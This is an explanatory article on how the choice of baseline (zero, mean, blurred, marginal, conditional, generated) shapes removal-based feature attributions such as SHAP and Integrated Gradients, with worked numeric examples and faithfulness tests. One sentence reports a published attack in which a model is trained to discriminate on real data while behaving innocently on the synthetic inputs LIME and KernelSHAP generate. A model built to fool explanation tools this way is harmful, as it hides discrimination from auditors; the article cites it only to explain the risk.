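# Choosing the baseline for removal-based feature attribution, and how the choice affects faithfulness

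## What does it mean to remove a feature from a model's input?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a column in a table, a patch of an image, a word in a text) a score for how much it contributed to the output. Many methods compute these scores by removing part of the input, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 published methods of this kind, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. They trace the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case that has some circumstance with a case that lacks it.

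Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a film review is positive, returns 0.1 for "The film was not good". To find out what "not" contributed, we would ideally run the classifier on the same sentence with nothing in the fourth position. This is impossible because the classifier converts each word into a list of numbers and computes with the lists. A list of zeros is still a list, and the classifier processes it like any other. Deleting "not" and closing the gap leaves "The film was good", a complete sentence with the opposite meaning. Another option is a padding token, the filler symbol that brings short texts up to a standard length, but if padding appeared only at the end of texts during training, the classifier was never trained on inputs with padding in the middle of a sentence. Replacing "not" with another word, such as "very", gives the classifier's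 output for "The film was very good".

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. A credit-scoring model with twelve inputs needs twelve numbers, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel, so blacking out a pixel still gives the classifier a value. Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with another, called the baseline. The baseline may be a single value or a distribution of values. With a distribution, one runs the model many times with different replacement values and averages the outputs. Either way, the new output reflects both the loss of the old value and the introduction of the new one, and further runs of the model cannot separate the two effects.

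### Keeping some features and filling in the rest

Let f be the model, x the input and N the set of its d features. For any subset S of N, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the baseline fills the other slots. With everything kept, v(N) is the ordinary prediction f(x). With nothing kept, v(∅) is the output on pure baseline. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common kinds of removal as one formula:

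v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z) ], with Z drawn from q

Here x_S is the set of kept values, Z is the set of replacement values, and E is the average over draws of Z from the distribution q. Choosing a baseline means choosing q, and most of the literature uses one of four choices.

| Baseline | Source of the replacement values | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen input b, such as all zeros | default values, single-reference |
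| Marginal | One random row of the data, which supplies all the removed features together | interventional |
| Product-of-marginals | A separate random row for each removed feature | independent marginals |
| Conditional | The distribution of the removed features given the kept ones | observational, on-manifold |

The terminology is confusing. Lin and colleagues use "baseline" only for a fixed replacement, while other authors use "baseline" or "reference" for any replacement. "Marginal" also has an unrelated meaning in "marginal contribution", the game theory term for what one player adds to a group.

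The marginal and product-of-marginals baselines fill in a single removed feature the same way. They differ only when two or more features are removed. If height and weight are removed, for example, the marginal baseline takes both values from the same person, while the product of marginals can combine one person's height with another's weight. Both ignore the values of the remaining features, which the conditional baseline takes into account. The three baselines would be identical if all the features were statistically independent, as Covert and colleagues point out, but features in real data rarely are.

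Covert and colleagues also require that v(S) not depend on the original values of the removed features. Two well-known techniques fail this requirement. Blurring part of an image removes fine texture but leaves a mountain recognisable. When LIME explains a prediction from a table, it replaces a discrete feature with a draw from the values that feature did *not* have, so the replacement still reveals something about the original value.

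### From outputs to scores

A model with 20 features has more than a million feature subsets S, each with its own v(S). That is too many values to read, so a removal-based method needs a rule for condensing them into one score per feature. Covert and colleagues describe every such method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks (such as the prediction or the error), and how it summarises the results. Explanations of single predictions usually track the prediction itself, and Lin and colleagues work with the remaining two choices, removal and summary.

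These choices are independent of each other, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. The well-known methods each use a fixed combination. Occlusion combines a zero baseline with one summary, and KernelSHAP, the practical version of SHAP, combines a marginal baseline with another. If the two disagree about an image, the difference may therefore come from the baseline, the summary, or both.

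Occlusion's summary is the ablation score, also known as leave-one-out. It removes one feature (or one group) from the full input and records the change:

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

Removing each feature once, on its own, takes little compute, but it misses redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either one may barely change the output, because the remaining word still conveys the praise. Both words then get scores near zero.

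The Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Start with every slot filled from the baseline. Restore the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. Then average that change over all possible orders. Collecting the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

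φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. Exact computation is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, so in practice software samples. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand:

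φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ]

Adding the two lines gives φ₁ + φ₂ = v({1,2}) − v(∅). For any number of features, Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its output on the baseline alone, whereas ablation scores are not guaranteed to.

The two summaries can disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Suppose "not" and "good" are the only features of the review, and the other words stay fixed. In this invented example, the classifier returns 0.5 with both slots filled from the baseline, 0.9 with only "good" restored, 0.3 with only "not" restored, and 0.1 for the real sentence. The ablation scores are 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for "good". The Shapley values are −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good". Both results for "good" are correct, but ablation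 measures only its effect when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages that effect with the increase of 0.4 that "good" produces on its own.

Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when the model, the input and the summary stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the fixed baseline (0, 0), v is 1 for the full input and 0 for every other subset, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With the fixed baseline (1, 0), feature 1's baseline value equals its actual value, so restoring it changes nothing and the Shapley values become 0 and 1.

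The baseline can change the total attribution as well as how it is split among the features, because the baseline determines v(∅). With a fixed baseline b, v(∅) is the model's output at b. With a marginal or conditional baseline, v(∅) is the average prediction over the data, so these two baselines always divide the same total, though they may divide it very differently.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

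If one prediction can receive several sets of scores, we need a standard for choosing among them. The usual standard is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A heat map with "not" in deep red looks plausible to English readers, but it is unfaithful if the classifier ignores "not" and bases its output on "film". Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, and give the example of a judge who relies on an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

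They also give a reason not to settle the matter by asking users. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Likewise, a baseline that produces tidier pictures does not necessarily explain the model more faithfully.

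Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Asking how faithful a method is, and where, also seems right for baselines, since a replacement that does well on tabular data may do badly on text.

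Removal-based scores come from the model's real outputs, but they can still misrepresent the model because the inputs that produce those outputs may be unrealistic. If we keep a patient's age of four and draw the weight from a random row of the data, the model may have to score a four-year-old who weighs ninety kilograms. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so training did little to determine the model's output. Sarpong and Commey call the model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation. If the prediction drops sharply when we remove a feature, the score is the same whether the feature was important or the replacement value produced an input the model handles erratically.

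Lin and colleagues make the danger precise with a bound on how far v(S) can differ between two models. Let Q be the probability that a filled-in input lands in some region of input space, and let B be a limit on the size of either model's output. Then the two values of v(S) differ by at most

(largest gap between the models in that region) × Q + 2B × (1 − Q)

Suppose the region is where real data lie and the two models agree perfectly there, so the first term is zero. If every filled-in input resembles real data, Q is 1, the second term is also zero, and the two models must receive identical attributions. If no filled-in input does, Q is 0 and the bound is 2B, which holds for any two models.

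A small example shows why the bound matters. Suppose the two features are always equal in the data. Then the models x₁x₂ and x₁² give the same output on every real input. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the first model's Shapley values are ½ and ½, and the second's are 1 and 0. The whole difference comes from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Defenders of the marginal baseline reply that the scores should differ, since x₁² ignores feature 2. This reply is more convincing for a formula someone wrote down than for a neural network whose behaviour off the data nobody chose. Someone can also choose that behaviour in bad faith. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed how to train a model that discriminates on real data but gives innocent outputs on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so that the explanations hide the discrimination.

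### The standard tests

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing features too. Two of the tests come from work on images in *RISE* (2018). Two others come from work on text, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adopted them for a benchmark of seven datasets.

- The deletion test removes features from the input in order of attributed importance and takes the area under the curve of the model's output, where a smaller area is better.
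- The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, and here a larger area is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked features R go, v(N) − v(N∖R), and it should be large.
- Sufficiency is the drop when only those features stay, v(N) − v(R), and it should be small.

The main attraction of these tests is that none of them needs a human opinion about what the model ought to have used. But each test is a calculation on v, so anyone who runs one must choose a baseline for it, in addition to the baseline used to compute the scores. For example, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes insertion as adding pixels to "an empty image", which has to be black, grey or a blur.

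## What does a fixed baseline such as zero assume?

The most common fixed baseline is an input of all zeros. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this choice "reasonable, although arbitrary" and justify it by how neural networks compute. Each unit of a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. If all the biases are zero and the function maps zero to zero, an all-zero input produces exactly zero for every class. Trained networks do have biases, but Ancona and colleagues observe that the output on a zero input is often still close to zero. When it is, v(∅) is about zero and the Shapley values add up to roughly the whole prediction, which makes them easy to read.

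They also point out that whatever value stands for "missing" is ambiguous, because the feature could really have that value. If a bank's model receives a zero for savings, the zero may mean that we removed the feature or that the customer has no savings. The model returns the same output in both cases.

A zero baseline is sometimes harmless. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a formula that predicts an investor's capital after ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, and a zero baseline attributes $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second. Zero works well here because investing zero dollars is the same as not investing. But a blood pressure of zero would mean that the patient is dead, so it doesn't represent an unknown blood pressure.

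### The linear case

The investment formula is linear, and for linear models we can work out exactly what the baseline does. Let x′ be the baseline input and let the model be

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Take any set S of kept features that leaves out feature i. Restoring i changes its term from wᵢx′ᵢ to wᵢxᵢ and leaves every other term alone, so the output changes by the same amount whatever S contains. The ablation score and the Shapley value are therefore both

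φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

People often explain a linear model by wᵢxᵢ alone, which implicitly compares xᵢ with zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 2a + 3b, where a is years in the current job and b is years as a customer. An applicant who has just changed jobs and has been a customer for four years has the input (0, 4) and scores 12.

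| Baseline | Score for a | Score for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 3 × (4 − 0) = 12 | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| (5, 4) | 2 × (0 − 5) = −10 | 3 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 12 − 22 = −10 |

With the zero baseline, the years as a customer account for everything and the job for nothing. With the baseline (5, 4), it is the other way round. We know this model completely, and it has no interactions between features and no erratic behaviour on unusual inputs. Baselines can therefore disagree even when the model handles out-of-distribution inputs well, because the scores depend on what we compare the input with.

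### Features that match the baseline

Both rows of the table contain a zero because a feature's value equals its baseline value. Feature 1 scored zero in x₁x₂ with the baseline (1, 0) for the same reason. The ablation score and the Shapley value of such a feature are zero in any model. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called "missingness", among the axioms behind SHAP. The rule is sensible if the feature really is absent, but a fixed baseline applies it to every feature that happens to have the baseline value.

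*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of zero, which would be fatal, an all-zeros baseline gives that reading no credit for the prediction of high risk. Similarly, in an image of a killer whale, a black or white baseline gives no credit to the parts of the whale that match it.

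Sturmfels and colleagues study this with Integrated Gradients, a method that does not remove features but still needs a baseline. It starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. The gradient at the input itself can be misleading because a confident classifier's output has often levelled off. A slight change to any pixel then does almost nothing, even if the classifier depends heavily on that pixel. Integrated Gradients therefore starts at a baseline image, blends it gradually into the real one, and averages the gradient along the way:

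IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′ as the starting point of its path to the input x. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values with a fixed baseline do, and the two methods give identical scores in a linear model. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, so it also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the classifier's output along the path, it rose steeply near the baseline and then flattened. Most of the credit therefore came from faint images close to the baseline, which look little like the photographs in the training data.

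Features whose values are close to the baseline can also lose credit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables whose state circles around two lobes. When the baseline is the average state, all three variables get low importance scores near the centre of the system, and two of them get moderate scores out on the lobes.

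### When zero means something else

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues write a linear model of height, weight and gender in two equivalent ways. One version codes male as 0 and the other as 1, with the coefficients adjusted so that both always give the same prediction. With a zero baseline, the same man's gender gets a score of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second. Being male therefore appears to have made no difference in the first version and to have lowered the prediction in the second.

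A mean baseline gives the same score under both codings. If half the people in the data are men, the average of the gender column is 0.5 under either coding, so the score is 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 in the first version and −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 in the second.

The same arithmetic applies to standardising, a very common step in preparing data. Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a zero in the standardised column is the mean of the original one. A zero baseline on standardised data is therefore a mean baseline. If the lender's applicants have on average been in their jobs for five years and been customers for four, standardising the two columns changes the scores from (0, 12) to (−10, 0), even though the software's baseline is still set to zero and the lender's predictions have not changed.

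Rescaling has a similar effect on images. Ancona and colleagues coded handwritten digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so their zero baseline was mid-grey. For one image of the digit 0, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle. If the background were coded as 0, those pixels would match the baseline and their scores would be zero.

The mean also has problems. Chen and colleagues point out that a mean of half male and half female never occurs in the data, and that the mean makes even less sense for a category with more than two unordered values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises the same concern about systems with many variables, where the average state may never occur. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which deals with microscope slides of tissue, also reports that the dataset mean often favours the dominant class.

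### Noise, blur and the most distant image

The mean image of a large photo collection is close to plain grey, so, like any other single-colour baseline, it can miss the importance of pixels that already match it. For photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues looked at four baselines that vary from pixel to pixel.

The most distant image sets each pixel to whichever end of the allowed range is farther from its real value. This solves the original problem, because no pixel can match its baseline. But the result is a crude negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about it, so the scores come from comparing the picture with its opposite rather than with an image that lacks that information.

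Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This matches an intuitive idea of missing detail, but pixels in smooth areas barely change, so edges and fine texture tend to get higher scores. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) saw this in *GANMEX* with a classifier that tells apples from oranges. With the blurred baseline, the attributions mostly highlighted the outlines of the fruit, as if the classifier relied on shape, even though apples and oranges have similar shapes.

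Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value from the full range. This avoids favouring any colour or edge, but some pixels land near their real values by chance and receive less attribution for reasons unrelated to the model. Gaussian noise centred on the photograph makes these near matches more likely, and if the noise is weak, the baseline is still a recognisable copy of the input. Averaging over many random baselines evens out these chance effects and replaces the fixed baseline with a distribution.

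A neat heat map can be unfaithful to the network. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner reveals the answer. The network learned to rely heavily on the patch, which they confirmed by removing it. A simple edge detector doesn't use the network at all, so it misses this reliance and draws a clean outline of the digit. The apple and orange maps should be read with the same caution, because Shih and colleagues judge them by what a reasonable classifier ought to use.

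Sturmfels and colleagues also ran a version of the deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removing the top-ranked pixels by filling in the mean or by blurring. Uniform noise and a baseline drawn from the training images did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. When they removed a box around the centre of each heat map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They reach no conclusion about which baseline is best.

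Later results suggest that the answer also depends on the attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three path methods on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a faithfulness score on which higher is better.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
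| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method has a different best baseline. Zero is the worst choice for ordinary Integrated Gradients and the best for the spectral version, which takes a different path from the baseline to the photograph. These results cover one classifier and one score, and they come from the paper that proposes the spectral method, but they are still evidence against any general ranking of baselines.

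### Baselines from another class

All the baselines so far try to represent missing information. Shih and colleagues instead want to explain why a classifier chose class A and not class B. An apple and an orange are both round, so an explanation of "apple and not orange" should point to the colour. Shih and colleagues argue that explaining the difference between the two class scores with a zero baseline fails to do this, because the score for "orange" probably stays near zero all the way from the black image to the photograph of the apple. Subtracting it therefore changes almost nothing, and the result is the ordinary explanation of "apple".

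Their baseline is the closest realistic image that belongs to the other class:

x′ = the image z in G that minimises ‖x − z‖

G is the set of realistic images of class B, and ‖x − z‖ is the pixel-wise distance between images x and z. Because the baseline must be close to the input, it should differ from it only where the classes differ. The blind spot then becomes useful because features that both images share get no credit. For example, the ideal baseline for explaining why a digit is a 0 and not a 6 keeps the C-shaped stroke on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

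Even the nearest training image of class B is often quite different from the input, so using it as the baseline makes the scores reflect unrelated differences such as the background. Shih and colleagues instead train an image generator. They reward it for images that look real, resemble the input, and lead the classifier under study to predict class B.

It matters that the baseline generator is trained with the classifier being explained. Training it with a separate classifier produced similar-looking baselines, but the heat maps barely changed when the explained model's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the maps could not have been specific to that model. When the generator was trained with the classifier being explained, the maps did change. I would treat this second result cautiously, because randomising the classifier also changed the baselines, and new baselines alone can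 alter a map.

Shih and colleagues ran a more direct test on a dataset made by pasting objects onto background scenes. They treated each combination of object and scene as its own class, so they knew which region separated any two classes. They then divided the average size of the scores in the shared region by the average size in the region that differed, so a lower ratio is better. When only the object differed, Integrated Gradients had a ratio of 0.71 with a zero baseline, 0.85 with the nearest training image and 0.46 with the generated image. When only the scene differed, the ratios were 2.44, 1.25 and 1.03. The generated baseline was clearly the best of the three, but the ratio of 1.03 means that its scores were still slightly larger on average in the shared object than in the scene. The method also requires training a generator, which becomes harder with many classes, few images per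 class or large images.

Medical researchers have arrived at similar baselines. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains a slide that contains a tumour by comparing it with patches from tumour-free slides. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes the ideal baseline for a diseased patient as the same patient with only the disease-related features changed to healthy values. Integrated Gradients then assigns attribution only to those features, because all the others match the baseline and fall in the blind spot. In practice this healthy version of the patient isn't available, so a generator has to approximate it. The scores got gradually worse as the baseline moved away from the ideal, through two kinds of generated images, towards all zeros.

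### Does the baseline have to be neutral?

Many authors require a baseline to be neutral, meaning that the model's output on it should favour nothing in particular. This is easy to check by running the model on the baseline. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular models, defends its zero baseline on the grounds that all 14 of its networks predict "no pattern" on an input of zeros. The check is worth doing, but it tests only the output, so an input of zeros can pass without resembling any real molecule.

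Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, have a stricter idea of neutrality. For a model with two classes, they place the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of one half. This is not what *WOMBAT* means by neutral, since a confident "no pattern" is far from the boundary. Morasso and colleagues add two more conditions:

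- The baseline must lie within the range of the real data, because training did little to shape the boundary elsewhere.
- It must be the boundary point closest to the input. The path from a distant point may cross the boundary several times, and the average gradient then mixes the effects of unrelated stretches of it.

The algorithm for finding boundary points starts from a data point and checks which class the model predicts. It then moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking larger steps when the predicted probability is further from one half, and repeats until the probability is close enough to one half. On small artificial datasets, it found the same boundary as existing tools. With the closest boundary point as the baseline, every feature received a positive score, while more distant baselines gave a mixture of positive and negative scores.

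Morasso and colleagues regard the positive scores as a sign of reliability, but they tested only Integrated Gradients and only on artificial data. The lender's model gives one reason for doubt. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score above 26. One applicant has the input (3, 11) and another has (15, 3), and both score 39. The closest boundary points are (1, 8) and (13, 0), so both applicants get attribution scores of 2 × 2 = 4 for the job and 3 × 3 = 9 for the years as a customer. Yet 33 of the first applicant's 39 points come from her years as a customer, while 30 of the second applicant's come from his job. In a linear model, using the closest boundary point as the baseline gives scores in proportion to the squared weights. For every applicant above the boundary, the scores are therefore all positive and rank the features in the same order, so they explain little about any single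 prediction.

Chen and colleagues doubt that a neutral baseline always exists, and suggest that no single input may be able to represent missing information.

The baseline also may not need to be neutral. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it "states the question being asked". *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) compares heart recordings with a recording taken at rest. The resting state is physiologically neutral, but it is also the state a doctor would want to compare with.

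The lender's first applicant, at (0, 4), may want to know why she scored 12 when a colleague at (5, 4) scored 22. The colleague is the right baseline for her question, even though he is not neutral. Against this baseline, the whole difference of −10 comes from her new job. Her years as a customer get an attribution of zero, which is correct as long as she takes it to mean that she and her colleague have the same value for that feature, not that the model doesn't use it.

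## Should the values filled in depend on the features that remain?

Sometimes no single reference stands out the way the colleague did for the lender's applicant. For such cases, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests averaging over many references. The data is the natural source for them, but there is more than one way to draw from it. Suppose we keep an applicant's age of 22 and remove her income. The marginal baseline replaces it with the income of a random person in the data, while the conditional baseline uses the income of a random 22-year-old.

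### The marginal and conditional value functions

Let S be the kept features, R the removed ones and X a random row of the data. The two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The vertical bar means "given that". In both formulas, the model runs on the kept values together with values for the removed features taken from a row of the data. The only difference is that the marginal baseline can use any row, while the conditional baseline can use only rows that match the input on all the kept features.

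Sundararajan and Najmi describe the conditional version as a simple procedure. They first average the model's output over every row of the data. They then restore the input's features one at a time, each time deleting the rows that differ from the input on that feature and averaging again. A feature's score is the change in the average when it is restored, averaged over all orders of restoring the features. With continuous features, almost no rows match exactly, so in practice the conditional distribution must be estimated, and the estimate may be poor.

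The two baselines are the same when the features are independent, because the matching rows then have the same mix of values in R as the whole dataset.

A linear model shows how marginal and conditional scores diverge as dependence grows. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the expected value of x₃ given x₂ = 1 is ρ. Restoring x₂ before x₃ therefore raises the output by 2 + 3ρ, because it also changes the expected value of x₃. Restoring x₂ after x₃ adds only 2 − 2ρ, because knowing x₃ = 1 has already moved the expected value of x₂ from 0 to ρ. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional scores of 2 + ρ/2 for x₂ and,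 by the same reasoning, 3 − ρ/2 for x₃. At ρ = 0 these equal the marginal scores, and as ρ approaches 1 both approach 2.5.

### The marginal baseline as an average of fixed baselines

Let r¹, …, rⁿ be the rows of the data. Then the marginal value function is

v(S) = (1/n) Σₖ f(x_S, rᵏ_R)

Each term of this sum is the value function for one fixed baseline, the row rᵏ. The Shapley formula multiplies the values of v by fixed weights and adds them up, so the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values:

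φᵢ(marginal) = (1/n) Σₖ φᵢ(fixed baseline rᵏ)

Much of what holds for fixed baselines therefore also holds for the marginal baseline. In a linear model, the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵏᵢ) is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean, so the marginal baseline gives the same scores as a mean baseline. If the lender's average applicant is (5, 4), the applicant at (0, 4) again gets −10 and 0. A feature that the model ignores gets zero from every fixed baseline, so it also gets zero from the average. A fixed baseline gives no credit to a feature that matches it, but this problem is milder with the marginal baseline because a feature loses credit only for the rows that share its value.

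The conditional baseline generally has no such decomposition. The rows that supply the replacement values change with S, so there is no single list of references to average over.

### Two models that never differ on real data

Suppose two binary features, a and b, are always equal in the data. Half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Model A outputs 10a. Model B outputs the same, plus 20 when a = 0 and b = 1.

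| Input (a, b) | Share of the data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | half | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | half | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | none | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 20 |

No test on real data could distinguish these models. For the input (1, 1), the three baselines give the following values of v and Shapley values.

| Baseline | Model | v(∅) | v({a}) | v({b}) | v({a, b}) | Score for a | Score for b |
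|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Zero | B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Marginal | A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Marginal | B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional | A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All the disagreement comes from v({b}), where we keep b = 1 and fill in a. The zero baseline sets a to 0 and runs the models on (0, 1), where model A returns 0 and model B returns 20. The marginal baseline sets a to 0 or 1, each half the time, so model B's value is ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15. The conditional baseline uses only rows with b = 1. In all of those a is also 1, so both models return 10.

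For model B with the marginal baseline, the two-feature formula gives

φ_a = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 15) = 0

φ_b = ½ (15 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 5

The averaging rule gives the same answer. With the row (0, 0) as a fixed baseline, model B's scores are 0 and 10. With the row (1, 1), the baseline equals the input and both scores are 0. The averages are 0 and 5.

So the zero and marginal baselines credit only a in model A and only b in model B, even though the models never differ on real data. The conditional baseline gives both models the same scores, but b then scores 2.5 in model A, whose formula doesn't contain b.

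### Removing a feature as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard the 2.5 for b as a plain error. Their example is model A without the factor of ten. Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. A falling barometer is a sign that a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X equals x.

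Janzing and colleagues apply this to the program that runs the model. They separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. A person's age may well affect her income, but typing a different age into one field leaves the income field alone. To find out what the entered values x_S do to the output, we should therefore set them and let the remaining fields vary as they usually do:

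E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. To derive it, we only need to know that the program's inputs cause its output, which is true of any program. We don't need a theory of how age, income and debt affect one another in the world.

In the example, *observing* b = 1 raises the expected output of model A from 5 to 10, because it implies that a = 1. *Setting* b = 1 while a varies leaves the expected output at 5. If the attribution is meant to measure what b does in model A, it should therefore be zero.

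The same argument favours the marginal baseline over the product of marginals. Intervening on some fields breaks their link with the others, but that is no reason to break the links among the fields we leave alone. Doing so can even change the total that the scores add up to. Under the product of marginals, all four inputs in the example are equally common, so model B's average output is 10 instead of 5. Its prediction of 10 then equals the average, so the scores, −2.5 for a and 2.5 for b, sum to zero. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with the model x₁x₂ on the same two rows, where the average output drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

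According to Janzing and colleagues, SHAP's creators defined it with the conditional baseline and used the marginal one only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal baseline. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

### Which axioms fail?

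People often justify Shapley values by the theorem that they are the only way to divide a payoff while satisfying a short list of axioms. Under one of these axioms, a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The 2.5 for b in model A doesn't violate this axiom, because keeping b raises v from 5 to 10 under the conditional baseline. But the theorem is about v, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that users want the axioms to hold for the model f. They restate the axioms for f and show that the conditional baseline breaks several of them.

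Conditional scores most clearly break the Dummy rule, which says that an unused feature gets a score of zero. A linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten features, but the conditional scores of the other seven were still not zero.

They also ask that raising a feature should not lower its score if raising it never lowers the output. Take f = 100x + y, with the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally common. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1, but the conditional score of y drops from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so seeing y = 0 reveals that x = 1. A reader of the two explanations would conclude that y lowers the output. The marginal scores of y are −0.67 and 0.33, which differ by 1, the same as the change in the output.

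Their argument that the conditional baseline violates linearity, the rule that the scores of a sum of models should be the sum of their scores, is weaker. They add two one-feature models, y² and x, and find that the score of y changes from 22.5 to 13.25. But the list of features has also changed. If both models take x and y as inputs from the start, y gets 11.25 in one and 2 in the other, which add up to 13.25. The example instead shows that adding an unused column to a model changes the conditional scores, which is the Dummy problem again.

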